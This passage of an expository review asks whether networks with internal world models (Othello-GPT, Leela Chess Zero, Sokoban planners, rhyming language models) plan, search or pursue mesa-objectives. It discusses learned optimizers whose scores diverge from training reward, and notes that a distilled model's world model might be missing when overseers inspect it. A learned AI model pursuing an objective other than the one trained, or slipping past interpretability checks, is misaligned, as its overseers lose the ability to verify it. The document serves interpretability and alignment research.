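The 2019 definition has a corresponding weakness, since people agree about what search is only in clear cases. *Searching for Search*, a November 2022 essay from the AI company Conjecture, describes some clear cases, such as Monte Carlo tree search. This method, used in many game-playing programs, generates candidate moves, evaluates them and concentrates on the promising ones. Evolution and gradient descent do something similar, but people disagree about whether to call them search.

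A broader definition of search is reducing many possibilities to one. Under this definition, selecting one of 2^N candidates takes N bits of selection, so choosing one of Black's five moves takes about 2.3 bits. The definition also includes image classifiers, which reduce a vast number of possible images to a single label, but people who discuss mesa-optimizers aren't worried about that kind of selection.

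Skilled searchers also avoid listing whole solutions. A chess player may look for threats first and immediately dismiss every move that doesn't meet them. This search considers threats rather than future board positions, so a probe trained to find those positions could miss it. The essay adds that transformers are unlikely to use textbook search because they have a fixed number of layers, which also keeps Othello-GPT from updating its board move by move. No layer runs twice, so the network has to learn a procedure for evaluating positions separately at each depth in the network where it needs one.

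*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a reply from the following winter, goes further. It compares a network to a grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time to explore a tree of variations and relies instead on habits formed over years of exploring such trees. It predicts that networks will contain "a messy stack of heuristics" with some search-like abilities, and that there will be no sharp line between networks that optimize and networks that do not. It also predicts that networks trained on chess or mazes will not solve them by applying one procedure repeatedly, but says that its arguments would need rethinking for architectures with more recurrence, which can reuse the same layers.

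Together, the essays make it doubtful that "does this network search?" always has a yes-or-no answer. They raise less doubt about narrower questions, such as whether a network represents a future move, represents more than one, or scores them. Researchers have asked these questions about three kinds of network.

### A chess network that uses future moves

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) left out the tree search and asked whether the network looks ahead on its own. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it outputs probabilities for the next move after a single pass. Without the search, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Its training rewarded it for reproducing the results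 of tree searches that an earlier version had carried out.

Leela receives the position directly, so it does not have to infer the board from a list of moves. It keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela might store information about a future move in the vector for the square where the piece will land. In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate from h4. If Leela looks ahead, information stored at h4 should help it choose the knight move to g6.

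They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles and discarded those that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, since these might not require lookahead. They also discarded those that Leela got wrong, because there would be no reason to expect it to represent the correct line. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

Their main method was *activation patching*. They made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position, but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the changed position. If this lowered the probability Leela gave to the right move, the original activations had held information Leela needed to choose it.

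The square of the third move (h4 in the example, counting each player's turn as one move) was unusually important. Replacing its activations in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing the same to the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. Jenner and colleagues excluded the changed square and the landing square of the first move from this comparison, since both matter for obvious reasons.

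An attention head in layer 12 often carries this information from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting that connection to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. A "rook head", for example, connects squares a rook's move apart. On puzzles that continue beyond the third move, blocking what these heads carry away from the third move's square lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. This suggests that Leela uses these heads to compute what the piece would do after it arrives.

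Finally, a simple probe on Leela predicted the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights.

The evidence covers only positions chosen to favour lookahead. The selected puzzles also include many sacrifices. Black captures on the square of White's first move in 83% of the puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, and the effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. The experiments also followed only one line of play. A network might examine one attractive line, find a flaw, and use a rule of thumb to choose a safe move instead, without comparing two lines. Jenner and colleagues therefore claim to have found lookahead, not search.

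Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and gives evidence that it considers several lines. Both results vary greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles it calls "forgotten", and concluded that learned priors can override Leela's lookahead. Finding lookahead inside a network therefore does not guarantee that the network will act on it.

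None of these experiments identifies a goal in Leela. The network could favour moves that lead to checkmate because many chess-specific rules favour them, without representing the goal of winning anywhere. This would count as lookahead but would not meet the 2019 definition of an optimizer.

### A network that plans how to push boxes

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The networks are recurrent: they run the same three layers three times for each move and carry their activations over to the next move. They learned to play through reinforcement learning, without being given a model of the game. The reward was 10 for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking it off again, and −0.1 for each step.

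Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the network solved an extra 4.7% of levels when it was made to wait six steps before its first move, which gave it more time to compute. The network also gained computing time by walking in circles, mostly at the start of a level, although each step costs reward. The forced wait removed about 75% of these early circles.

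Extra thinking time could also help a network that applies heuristics in several stages, so they looked for the plan itself. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which a box on it would later move. The best probe had an F1 score of 86.4 out of 100. They then changed the activations so that the probe predicted a different direction, and the network followed the new direction 43.7% of the time on average. This rate rises to 77.8% if a case counts as a success when any of the three other directions worked, which allows for pushes that would obviously ruin the level.

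Taufeeque and colleagues took the Othello paper as their standard of evidence and judged that they had conclusive evidence that a plan guides the network's actions. But they distinguished a plan, which is a sequence of intended actions, from search, which compares many plans. They found no two plans represented at once and no values for choosing between plans, so their probes provided "very little evidence" of search.

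In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested a network of the same design against three requirements for planning. A planner must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it does. For the first, they probed for future movements of the player and the boxes. The probes did far better on the network's activations than on the raw board, so they were not simply solving the level themselves. For the second, they watched how the decoded plans changed. In one level, the plan first showed a direct route for a box, then switched to a longer one because the direct route was blocked. Plans grew forward from boxes and backward from targets at the same time, which resembles bidirectional search. For the third, they edited the plans and found that this steered the network's behavior. The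 evidence for the second requirement consists mainly of examples, and Bush and colleagues call it qualitative.

#### Inside the planning algorithm

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) moves from observing the network's plans to explaining how it makes them. The network stores its activations in 96 grids, or channels, each laid out like the level. In 59 of them, a high value on a square indicates that the player or a box will leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing the values these 59 channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the network's success rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, whereas doing it to 37 of the 59, chosen at random, lowered it by 41.3%.

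The weights connecting the channels build the plan in roughly this way:

1. Boxes and targets create short pieces of path next to them.
2. If a box will move right from one square, the weights activate "right" on the next square too. Other weights let a path turn a corner.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These travel back along the path and erase its last steps, so that another route can take over.
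4. Where two routes leave a square in different directions, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins.

The second step contains part of δ, because the weights encode where the box ends up after a push. The fourth step compares alternatives. When the researchers removed the connections through which two equally good routes suppress each other, both routes stayed active. These routes are the competing plans that the 2024 study could not find.

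Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is an agentic mesa-optimizer and that it answers the question of whether mesa-optimizers exist. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call it a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer" that contains a plan, a transition model and "sort of a value function".

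The last phrase is hedged because the definition requires an explicit objective. The strength of a path does act as a score, since targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the network follows the strongest path. But the score does not include the path's length, although training penalized the network for every step. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because paths grow only a few squares at a time, so the shorter one connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the network take the longer route.

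This gap between training reward and learned score is harmless here, but it is the kind Hubinger and colleagues warned about. Whether the network fully meets their definition depends on how explicit an objective must be. The scores sit in the same channels as the plan, so it is hard to separate the goal from the search. The evidence for the search is much stronger, and the researchers found the same main mechanisms in four more networks trained from different random starting weights. These networks can reuse their layers, so they fall under the exception in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*.

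The network also illustrates the dispute over Kenton and colleagues' test. Adding a wall can change what happens when the player pushes a box to the right, and the network responds by planning another route. But if the game is changed so that "right" moves the player left, the frozen network cannot learn this from the picture of the level. Whether it adapts to changes in what its actions do therefore depends on whether the wall counts as part of the rules or as an ordinary fact about the level.

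### Rhymes chosen in advance

A language model writes one token at a time, but a rhyme constrains a word several tokens later. In 2025 Anthropic studied this in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one couplet, the first line ends with "grab it" and the second with "starving rabbit". The researchers initially guessed that the model wrote the second line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end.

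To check, they broke the model's activations down into *features*, components that respond to recognizable things such as a particular word. Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, the line ended in "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they injected features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. The model also changed the words leading up to the ending. For instance, after a first line about moonlight, injecting "green" produced a line about a meadow.

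In these examples, a future word clearly influences the words before it. The result does not show that the model scored "rabbit" against "habit" and chose the better one. Later researchers have mostly asked how common the effect is and how much of the line the planned word controls.

*What's the plan?* (2026) separates planning into two stages. In forward planning, a representation of the coming rhyme appears at the end of the first line. In backward planning, the model chooses the words in between to lead up to that rhyme. The same can happen in answers to questions, where a model has to choose "a" or "an" to fit a noun it has not yet written. *What's the plan?* describes the Claude study as qualitative and replaces its elaborate tools with a simple edit that adds the average difference between two sets of activations. In 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, this edit could change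 both the rhyme and the words before it.

Other results give less support to the idea that models plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) ran similar edits on Qwen-3, a family of open models. In the versions with 8 and 14 billion parameters, editing the rhyme features changed both the final word and the words before it. The experimenters then gave the altered beginning of the line to the unedited model. If the new words had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have completed the line with that rhyme. Instead, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated because the test used only couplets the model had already rhymed successfully. Still, it suggests that the intermediate words did little to prepare for the new ending.

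The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they use different standards for backward planning. An edit can change the middle of a line without making it lead to the new rhyme. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a similarly strict standard. It requires the same internal representation to cause both the planned word and a context that fits it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases, such as writing "an" because "accountant" will follow. In rhyming couplets, the models often identify a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

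Probes and edits can also disagree, as they did in Othello. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. In all three, linear probes could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the end of the first line, and more easily in larger models. But when Ma and Rui replaced those activations, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on them. The other models evidently carried information about the rhyme at that point but didn't use it to choose the rhyming word.

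All of this concerns planning within a single pass through a network. If a model writes out several options and compares them before it answers, its search is visible in the text, so no probe is needed to detect it.

### Present facts and future choices

The Othello experiments used many of the same tools but measured different things:

| | Othello-GPT | Leela | Sokoban networks | Language models |
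|---|---|---|---|---|
| What probes or features reveal | Who owns a disc now | Where a piece will land two moves later | Which way a box will go | Which word will end the next line |
| What an edit changes | A disc on the present board | Information on a future move's square | A planned push | A planned word |
| What the researchers then check | Which next moves the network treats as legal | Whether it still finds the right first move | Whether it follows the new plan | The final word and those before it |
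| Comparison of alternatives | Not tested | Some evidence from Cruz | Competing routes suppress each other | Not established |
| Explicit objective | Not tested | Not tested | Partial, in the strength of paths | Not tested |

The first row shows the largest difference. The correct label for a disc in Othello exists before the network makes its prediction, but the label for a square in Sokoban depends on what the network does later, so experimenters can fill it in only after the level ends.

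Labels of this kind carry an extra risk of error because the future is often predictable from the present. A probe may compute the next moves itself from a good description of the current position. Accurate prediction of a future move is therefore weaker evidence than accurate recovery of a disc's owner, unless a control rules out that possibility. For this reason, Bush and colleagues also trained probes on the raw Sokoban board, and Jenner and colleagues discarded every puzzle that a weaker chess network could solve.

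## Why the board was not taken as evidence of search or goals

The case for treating Othello-GPT as a predictor with an internal board, rather than as a planner, has four premises:

1. The network computes the current board and uses it to predict the next move.
2. When the training games consist of random legal moves, the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability, and the current board determines which moves are legal.
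3. Neither looking ahead nor ranking outcomes would therefore lower the training loss.
4. The experimenters reported no candidate plans, no evaluations of plans and no objective inside the network.

These premises support only the conclusion that the Othello experiments give no good reason to think the network plans. Showing that this network contains no planner, or that language models in general contain none, would require further evidence.

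The edits show that the network uses its board, but a planner would need the board too. Turning D4 black would change the moves of the cautious program from the previous section just as it changes Othello-GPT's predictions. The error count used to score the edits doesn't distinguish Othello-GPT from a planner either. It measures whether the N highest-ranked moves are the N legal ones, so a network that ranked the legal moves from best to worst, above all the illegal ones, would get a perfect score.

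A preference among legal moves would show up only in the probabilities. Li and colleagues compared the edited network's predictions with a uniform distribution over the legal moves and found that the edits moved the predictions closer to that distribution. The training loss gives a stronger reason to expect no preference.

### Random games do not reward foresight

Suppose *n* moves are legal, and the program that generates the training games picks each of them with probability 1/*n*. If the network gives move *a* the probability *q*(*a*), its expected loss is

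−(1/*n*) Σ log *q*(*a*) = log *n* + KL(*u* ‖ *q*),

where the sum runs over the legal moves and *u* is the uniform distribution over them. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *q* is from *u*. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the network gives every legal move exactly 1/*n*.

After E3 and D3, Black has five legal moves, and the lowest possible expected loss is log 5, or about 1.61. Suppose a network computed that C3 leaves White only three replies, and therefore gave C3 a probability of 0.4 and the other four moves 0.15 each. Its expected loss would be 1.70, so training would push it back toward equal probabilities even though its count of White's replies was correct.

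Brodjian and colleagues calculated exactly the lowest possible loss for random Othello games, which is 2.011 per move. Their network reached 2.029, while a predictor that ignores the game so far gets 4.094. The gap of 0.018 between the network and the minimum means that the network can favour some legal moves over others only slightly. Even if none of the gap came from mistakes about the board, a gap of this size in a position with five legal moves would allow the network to give one move a probability of 28% and the others 18% each.

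A step is missing between the second premise and the third. Lookahead could still be useful even though the current board determines the ideal prediction. The best move in chess also depends only on the current position, yet finding it can take a great deal of search. Lookahead is useless for the Othello prediction because one can check whether a move is legal by following lines of discs on the current board alone.

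This would change if the training games were random in a different way. Li and colleagues write that they produced the games by "uniformly sampling leaves" of the game tree, where a leaf is the end of a complete game. Read literally, this makes every complete game equally likely, which is different from making every move equally likely. The probability of a move *a* on board *s* would then be

N(δ(*s*, *a*)) / Σ N(δ(*s*, *b*)),

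where N counts the complete games that can follow a board and the sum runs over all legal moves *b*. To see the effect, imagine that games ended after White's next reply. Given the numbers of replies in the previous section, a sample of complete games would contain C2 and C6 27% of the time each, C4 18%, and C3 and C5 14% each. A network could lower its loss by counting White's replies, and it would be looking ahead although nobody in the training games was trying to win.

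The literal reading, that complete games were sampled uniformly, is almost certainly wrong. Nanda, like Brodjian and colleagues, describes the generator as choosing uniformly among the legal moves at each turn. Sampling complete games uniformly would also require counting the continuations of each position in a tree of about 10^58 games. So the second premise holds, but because of how the programmers drew their random games, not because of next-move prediction itself.

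The calculation also describes an ideal predictor, and a real network may benefit from computations that an ideal one would not need. Training adds up the loss over all the moves in a game, and the network can use its computation for earlier moves when it predicts later ones. At move 20, for example, it could work out which discs each possible next move would flip, leaving less to compute for the board at move 21. Because the network has only eight layers, this might remove part of the 0.018. Such a network would be computing future boards, which would make its world model more like a simulator. It would still not be planning, because it would compute those boards to make the next prediction easier, not to choose the present move.

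### Probes find only what researchers train them to find

The fourth premise is an absence of findings, which means little if nobody looked for them. Li and colleagues trained probes only for the current board. Nanda and colleagues also trained probes for the discs that the latest move had flipped. Neither group trained probes for possible future boards or for how good a position is.

The chess results show how much the choice of probe target matters. Jenner and colleagues could read a move two turns ahead from Leela's activations because they had trained a probe for that move. If they had trained probes only for the current position, they would have found what Leela already receives as input and learned nothing about lookahead.

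The better reason to doubt that the synthetic model contains a planner is that a planner would not have lowered its loss. A planner needs many weights that work together, and a network with random initial weights is very unlikely to contain one. Gradient descent changes the weights in directions that reduce the loss. It can leave behind some useless structure, but it seems unlikely to build a complete planner as a side effect. The network also has little room for one, since it seems to use about five of its eight layers to compute the board and the rest to find the legal moves.

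This makes a planner in the synthetic model unlikely, though no experiment has shown that there isn't one. A direct test would have to probe for conditional outcomes, such as who would own D4 if Black played C4, because the moves are random and even a network that looked ahead could not predict the next board. The test would also need a control, because a good enough classifier could work out the answer from the present board. A negative result would be meaningful only if the same kind of probe succeeded on a network known to look ahead.

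Othello-GPT gives each of 60 squares a score, as any classifier does with its possible answers, so the scoring alone isn't evidence of search or goals. The scores separate legal moves from illegal ones but don't rank the legal moves by what would follow, as a player with a goal would need to do.

### Whether the network "cares" about legal moves

People who doubted that Othello-GPT plans still described it in the language of goals. Nanda wrote that "literally the only thing Othello-GPT cares about is playing legal moves", but he was explaining how the network uses its capacity. The board takes up about 128 of the 512 dimensions of the residual stream, and he thought the network could devote that large a share to it because it had nothing else to predict. He expected language models to devote a smaller share to a world model, because they have many other things to predict and a shortcut that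 uses less capacity may often do almost as well.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, replied that Nanda's sentence was not known to be strictly true. Training a network to predict legal moves does not guarantee that its internal goals, or its behaviour in new situations, will match that task. Nanda thought his claim was uncontroversial for such a small network and such a clean task, but agreed that it would be dubious to say that GPT-4 cares only about predicting the next token. He also suggested saying instead that Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the network's weights during training, "cares" about legal moves, and Turner was happy with that wording.

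The new wording attributes the goal to the training process instead of the network. Training had a base objective, which was to reduce a loss that was lowest for a network that treated all legal moves alike. The network itself may or may not have a mesa-objective, meaning an objective it pursues through its own search. If it performs no search, it has no mesa-objective, and it is equally wrong to say that it cares about legal moves or that it secretly cares about winning.

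Turner's worry about new situations is easier to test than his worry about goals. The edited boards that no legal game can reach are new situations, and the synthetic model still predicted the legal moves on nearly all of them. Its behaviour therefore matches the training task some way outside the training data. A network that checks each square by fixed rules could behave this way, and so could one that has legality as a goal, so the result does not settle Turner's question about the inside of the network.

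### A network that could have gained from looking ahead

The third premise fails for the championship model. Its training games came from people who were trying to win, and a player's intentions make some legal moves much more likely than others.

The cautious program from the previous section, which leaves White as few replies as possible, shows how much a predictor can gain. Suppose three networks predict its moves. One knows only which moves are legal. Another also counts the discs that each move would flip, and expects the program to flip as many as possible. The last works out White's replies. Their lowest expected losses in the two positions discussed earlier are:

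| What the network computes | After E3, D3 | After E3, F3 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | 1.61 | 1.39 |
| Also the number of flips | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Also White's replies | 0.69 | 0 |

Counting flips predicts the program's move as well as looking ahead does in the first position, but it does not help in the second, where F4 can be identified only by considering the opponent's replies.

Training on the cautious program's games would therefore reward lookahead, but it would also reward any other method that gives the same answers. A network could learn which patterns of discs tend to go with few replies without ever computing a reply. How well this works depends on the network's size and how many games it sees. Leela learned to reproduce the results of searches and acquired some lookahead of its own, which is evidence that lookahead can emerge from this kind of training. But Leela is about four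 times as large as Othello-GPT and doesn't need to use any layers to work out where the pieces are.

Little is known about the championship model except that it makes some illegal moves, its saliency maps are untidy, and its internal board has about six wrong squares. Li and colleagues write in a caption that the model learns to make "strategically good" moves, but they measured only whether its moves were legal. They did not report how often it predicted the expert's actual move or how well it would play against an opponent. They also did not look for lookahead, so their results leave open whether the model has any.

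A search for lookahead in this model would have to rule out simpler explanations of good moves. In Othello, corners are valuable because nobody can flip a disc there. A disc on B2 often lets the opponent take the corner at A1, so strong players usually avoid that square. A network can learn to avoid B2 without looking ahead, because experts rarely play there. A better test would use positions where experts do play B2 because they have seen that the opponent can't exploit it. If the network predicts B2 in these positions and a smaller network trained on the same games doesn't, researchers could check whether the larger network's prediction depends on information about the opponent's reply. Jenner and colleagues used a weaker chess network in the same way to find suitable puzzles.

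Even then, a negative result would be hard to interpret. A network that gets six squares wrong may be unable to look ahead usefully, because any sequence of moves it explored would start from the wrong board. Training a new network on several million games between strong Othello programs would be a better test, because it would combine the synthetic model's large quantity of data with the purposeful play of the championship games.

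### Predicting people who have aims

Language models are more like the championship model than the synthetic one in this respect, because people usually write to achieve something. Someone who knows that a letter is meant to get a refund can predict its next sentence better than someone who knows only its topic.

Jacob Andreas builds on this idea in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). He argues that a language model can infer from a text what its author is likely to believe and want, and form an internal representation of this. The representation can then influence the text the model generates, much as an author's intentions influence what the author writes. Although training never shows the model anyone's intentions directly, it can learn to represent them because they help to predict what comes next, just as Othello-GPT can learn to represent the board. Andreas says that language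 models model intentional communication in this narrow sense, and he describes the models of that time as error-prone.

Researchers can measure part of this in chess. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Adam Karvonen (2024) trained transformers to predict the next character in records of human games from Lichess. As in Othello, linear probes could read the board from the activations, and edits to this internal board changed the network's moves accordingly. But the activations also contained an estimate of the players' strength, which would have been useless to the Othello model trained on synthetic games, because those games had no good or bad players.

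Karvonen then tested whether the network used this estimate. He subtracted its average activations in games between weak players from its average activations in games between strong ones, and added the result to its activations while it played against a weak setting of the chess engine Stockfish. In games that started with 20 random moves, this raised the network's win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. In ordinary games, where it already won about 70% of the time, the edit added only about three percentage points.

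One explanation is that random opening moves look like weak play, so the network continues the game as weak players would. The edit makes it continue as if the players were strong. This can't be the full explanation, since positions after random moves are also unfamiliar, and the network may play them badly for that reason too. The edit recovered only about half of the lost performance, but it did so without teaching the network anything, so the network must have been able to play better than it did.

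This result counts against the idea that the network wants to win. A player who wants to win plays as well as they can, whatever the opening looked like. Karvonen's network played below its ability when the earlier moves looked like those of weak players, as one would expect of a system that predicts moves. It represents something about the players and uses this to imitate them, mistakes included.

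Representing a player's aims therefore differs from having them in at least one testable way. The aim of a player being predicted should change when the evidence about that player changes, whereas an aim of the network's own should persist across games and players and affect the output even when this makes the prediction worse. Karvonen's edit changed the skill with which the network pursued the players' aim but not the aim itself, since weak and strong players both want to win. A more direct test would use game records in which some players were trying to lose, and check whether an edit could switch the network between the two aims.

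Even with this distinction, a predictor could contain a planner. The most accurate way to predict a strong player may be to look ahead as that player does. A network that did this would search for winning moves for as long as it was predicting someone who wanted to win. Such a search could count as optimization under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, even though the network's standard for choosing moves would depend on the context. A person playing against the network would face much the same moves whether the aim of winning belonged to the network or to the player it was predicting.

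The argument about the synthetic model can't be extended to language models, because they learn from text by people who plan, and developers usually train them further with rewards for successful results. The argument assumes that foresight would not lower the loss, which is false for such training, and the experiments on rhyming couplets have already found some planning ahead. Whether a given language model plans has to be tested on that model.

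### Playing perfectly with almost no model of the game

So far the question has been whether a world model implies a planner. In the discussion of Nanda's post, the championship model's inaccurate board also prompted the opposite question.

A reader suggested building a better player by first training a network on legal moves, so that it learned an accurate board, and then freezing its weights and adding new layers trained to play well. The player would have to include a good world model, and researchers could study how the new layers used it. Nanda thought this might work, but warned that the finished network might not use the board if it learned simpler heuristics.

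Gwern expected the scheme to fail in the limit, because an agent trained for reward needs to model the world only as far as this helps it get reward. A perfect player can therefore ignore every feature of the board that does not affect its choice. His extreme example was a version of Othello with a "win" button that the agent may press on its first turn. The best possible agent presses it and learns nothing about Othello. His other example was databases of perfect play for chess endings with few pieces. They play far better than any human, but nobody would find chess concepts in them.

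The database example is less clear than the button example. Many databases store a value for each position, such as a win in twelve moves, instead of the move to play. A program that uses one must list its legal moves, work out the position after each, and look up the values. It therefore needs δ, although the database doesn't contain it. Only a table that stored the best move for every position could be used to play without any rules for how moves change the board.

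Turner doubted that trained networks would reach the limit Gwern described. He said developers stop training language models long before such a limit, because further training would be a poor use of computing power. Even if networks did reach it, many different networks can produce the same perfect play, and some would use a world model while others would use heuristics. He therefore thought it more useful to ask which internal structures training tends to produce from a given starting point.

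Gwern accepted much of this for large systems. He thought a future GPT model used to control a robot would keep most of its knowledge of the world, including knowledge it did not need for the job. But a small, fast model trained to copy the large one might lose much of that knowledge. Researchers who hoped to check the small model's safety by examining its world model might then find the relevant part missing.

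Turner and Gwern also disagreed about the phrase "wants to maximize reward". Turner suspected that Gwern was using "agent" for both the learning process and the network it produces, a confusion that Nanda's talk of "caring" had also encouraged. Gwern answered that some algorithms plainly do optimize reward, such as a tree search that compares moves by their expected reward. Turner agreed, and limited his objection to methods that use reward only to adjust the network's weights. A network trained this way may have no representation of reward.

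Gwern's theoretical point about what optimal play requires is sound, but the championship model is a poor example of it. He took the model's inaccurate board as a sign that a better player had discarded information it did not need. But the model learned only to predict human moves and was never rewarded for winning. It also attempted an illegal move in one position out of twenty, which a player that had discarded only useless information would not do. The simpler explanation for the inaccurate board is that the championship model had less than a hundredth of the synthetic model's training data.

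### Agents that must contain a world model

A theorem published two years later seems to contradict Gwern. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. More precisely, the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, contains all the information needed to simulate the environment.

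The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can observe fully, and at least two actions. The environment's rules do not change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal along with the current state. A goal may consist of up to *n* steps in sequence, such as reaching one state and then another, and may include alternatives. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − ε) times the best chance any agent could have.

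If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, it is then possible to compute an estimate P̂ from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − ε))).

For an agent that always does as well as possible, goals of up to 201 steps determine a probability of 0.75 to within about 0.04. The bound tightens as the goals get longer or the agent gets more reliable. It is uninformative for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, and Richens and colleagues show that such agents need not have a world model.

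In the proof, the agent chooses between bets. On the icy floor from the previous section, a mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75. Suppose an agent on this floor will make 20 attempts to go right, and its first action commits it to either the goal that more than *r* attempts succeed or the goal that at most *r* do. The chance that more than 14 succeed is 62%, and the chance that more than 15 succeed is 41%. A competent agent therefore chooses "more than *r*" up to *r* = 14 and "at most *r*" from *r* = 15 on. Someone who sees only these choices can infer that about 14.5 attempts in 20 succeed, or 73%, which is close to the true 75%. By repeating this for every state and action, an observer can reconstruct δ.

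The theorem is compatible with the "win" button because it concerns agents with many goals, while Gwern's argument concerns narrow ones. The agent that presses the button is perfect at one task, but it could not take the corner at A1 and then lose if someone asked it to. An agent that could carry out any such request would need a model of which moves lead to which boards, and its choices would reveal that model. The theorem also supports Gwern's expectation that a large model with many uses would keep more of its world model than a small copy made for one job.

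The two arguments also use different senses of "world model". Richens and colleagues require only that the transition probabilities can be worked out from the agent's policy. An enormous table listing the right action for every state and goal would meet this requirement, even though it computes nothing like a board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define a world model in terms of a network's activations, which would exclude such a table. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that probes will find an editable state inside a general agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to settings where the agent can't observe everything and chance plays a larger part.

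None of this applies directly to Othello-GPT, which receives no goals. Othello doesn't meet the conditions on the environment either, because every move adds a disc, so no earlier board can return. More importantly, the implication runs from general competence to a world model, so it gives no reason to infer an agent from a world model.

Still, finding something that a planner needs is very slight evidence for a planner. Bayes' rule gives

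P(planner | board) = P(planner) × P(board | planner) / P(board) ≤ P(planner) / P(board).

Suppose that before the experiments someone thought Othello-GPT had a 1% chance of containing a planner and a 50% chance of containing a board. Finding the board could raise their estimate for a planner to 2% at most. If they had been 90% sure of finding a board, because legal moves depend on it, their estimate for a planner could rise only to about 1.1%.

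## How the result was used in arguments about understanding and agency

Li and colleagues used "world" model to mean a model of the current position of the discs. They did not say that the network understands Othello, and they did not discuss whether it is a tool or an agent. Readers raised both questions in response to the result and added premises that the experiments do not establish.

### The crow at the window

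In his essay for The Gradient, Li explained the result with a parable he credits to Wattenberg. Two friends often play Othello near an open window and say only the names of their moves. A crow sits outside, where it cannot see the board. After many games it starts calling out its own moves, nearly all of them legal. While cleaning the windowsill, the host finds two kinds of birdseed laid out in a grid that matches the last game. At the next visit, the crow nudges a seed after each move and looks over the grid before it calls. The visitor distracts the crow and rearranges the seeds, and the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

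Li concludes that the crow in his parable relies on more than surface statistics and has a representation of the game that people can read and use to steer the crow. The crow may not know what makes a good move, that winning makes people happy, or that one friend once played badly on purpose to cheer up the other. Li declines to say whether the crow "understands" anything or is intelligent. The parable leaves open whether the crow has any standard for good moves, which a planner would need.

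The parable makes the network look somewhat better than it is. The crow keeps its seeds and updates them after each move, whereas Othello-GPT works out the board afresh from the whole list of moves and loses any edit to it when the next move arrives. The seeds are also visible, so nobody has to ask whether a probe computed part of the board. And a crow has wants of its own, so it is easy to imagine it joining the game. Li's wording suggests that the network has wants too when he writes that the saliency maps let an Othello player understand its "goal, to make legal moves", much as Nanda's did when he wrote of what the network "cares about".

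Li also warns against applying the result to language models too quickly. In Othello, he writes, the board is a "sufficient statistic" for predicting the next move, meaning it contains everything useful in the list of moves. (This is true of the random games, though perhaps not of games between experts.) For a real language model, researchers know at best a small fraction of what the corresponding world model would contain.

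### Andrew Ng's inference

Researchers were already divided over whether language models could understand language. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2022 survey in which about half of natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could do so in some non-trivial sense.

In *Does AI Understand the World?* (2023), Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, is comfortable saying that language models understand the world to some extent, a conclusion Li had declined to draw. He reasons that Othello-GPT built a world model, that models trained on human text surely do so too, and that a system with a complex enough model of the world understands it to a degree. He grants that there is no agreed scientific test for understanding, which makes the question a philosophical one.

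The board supports the start of this argument, but Ng goes a little beyond the evidence when he says that the network also discovered the rules. Researchers have found detectors for most of the patterns that make a move legal, but no general procedure for updating the board. The argument depends much more on the step from Othello to human text, which Othello-GPT supports least because no text determines the world as completely as a list of moves determines a board. Ng's separate evidence for this step is that a model fine-tuned to follow instructions in English can also follow them in other languages. This suggests that the model represents something common to several languages, but it could do so without tracking a changing state of affairs, which is what the Othello experiments demonstrated.

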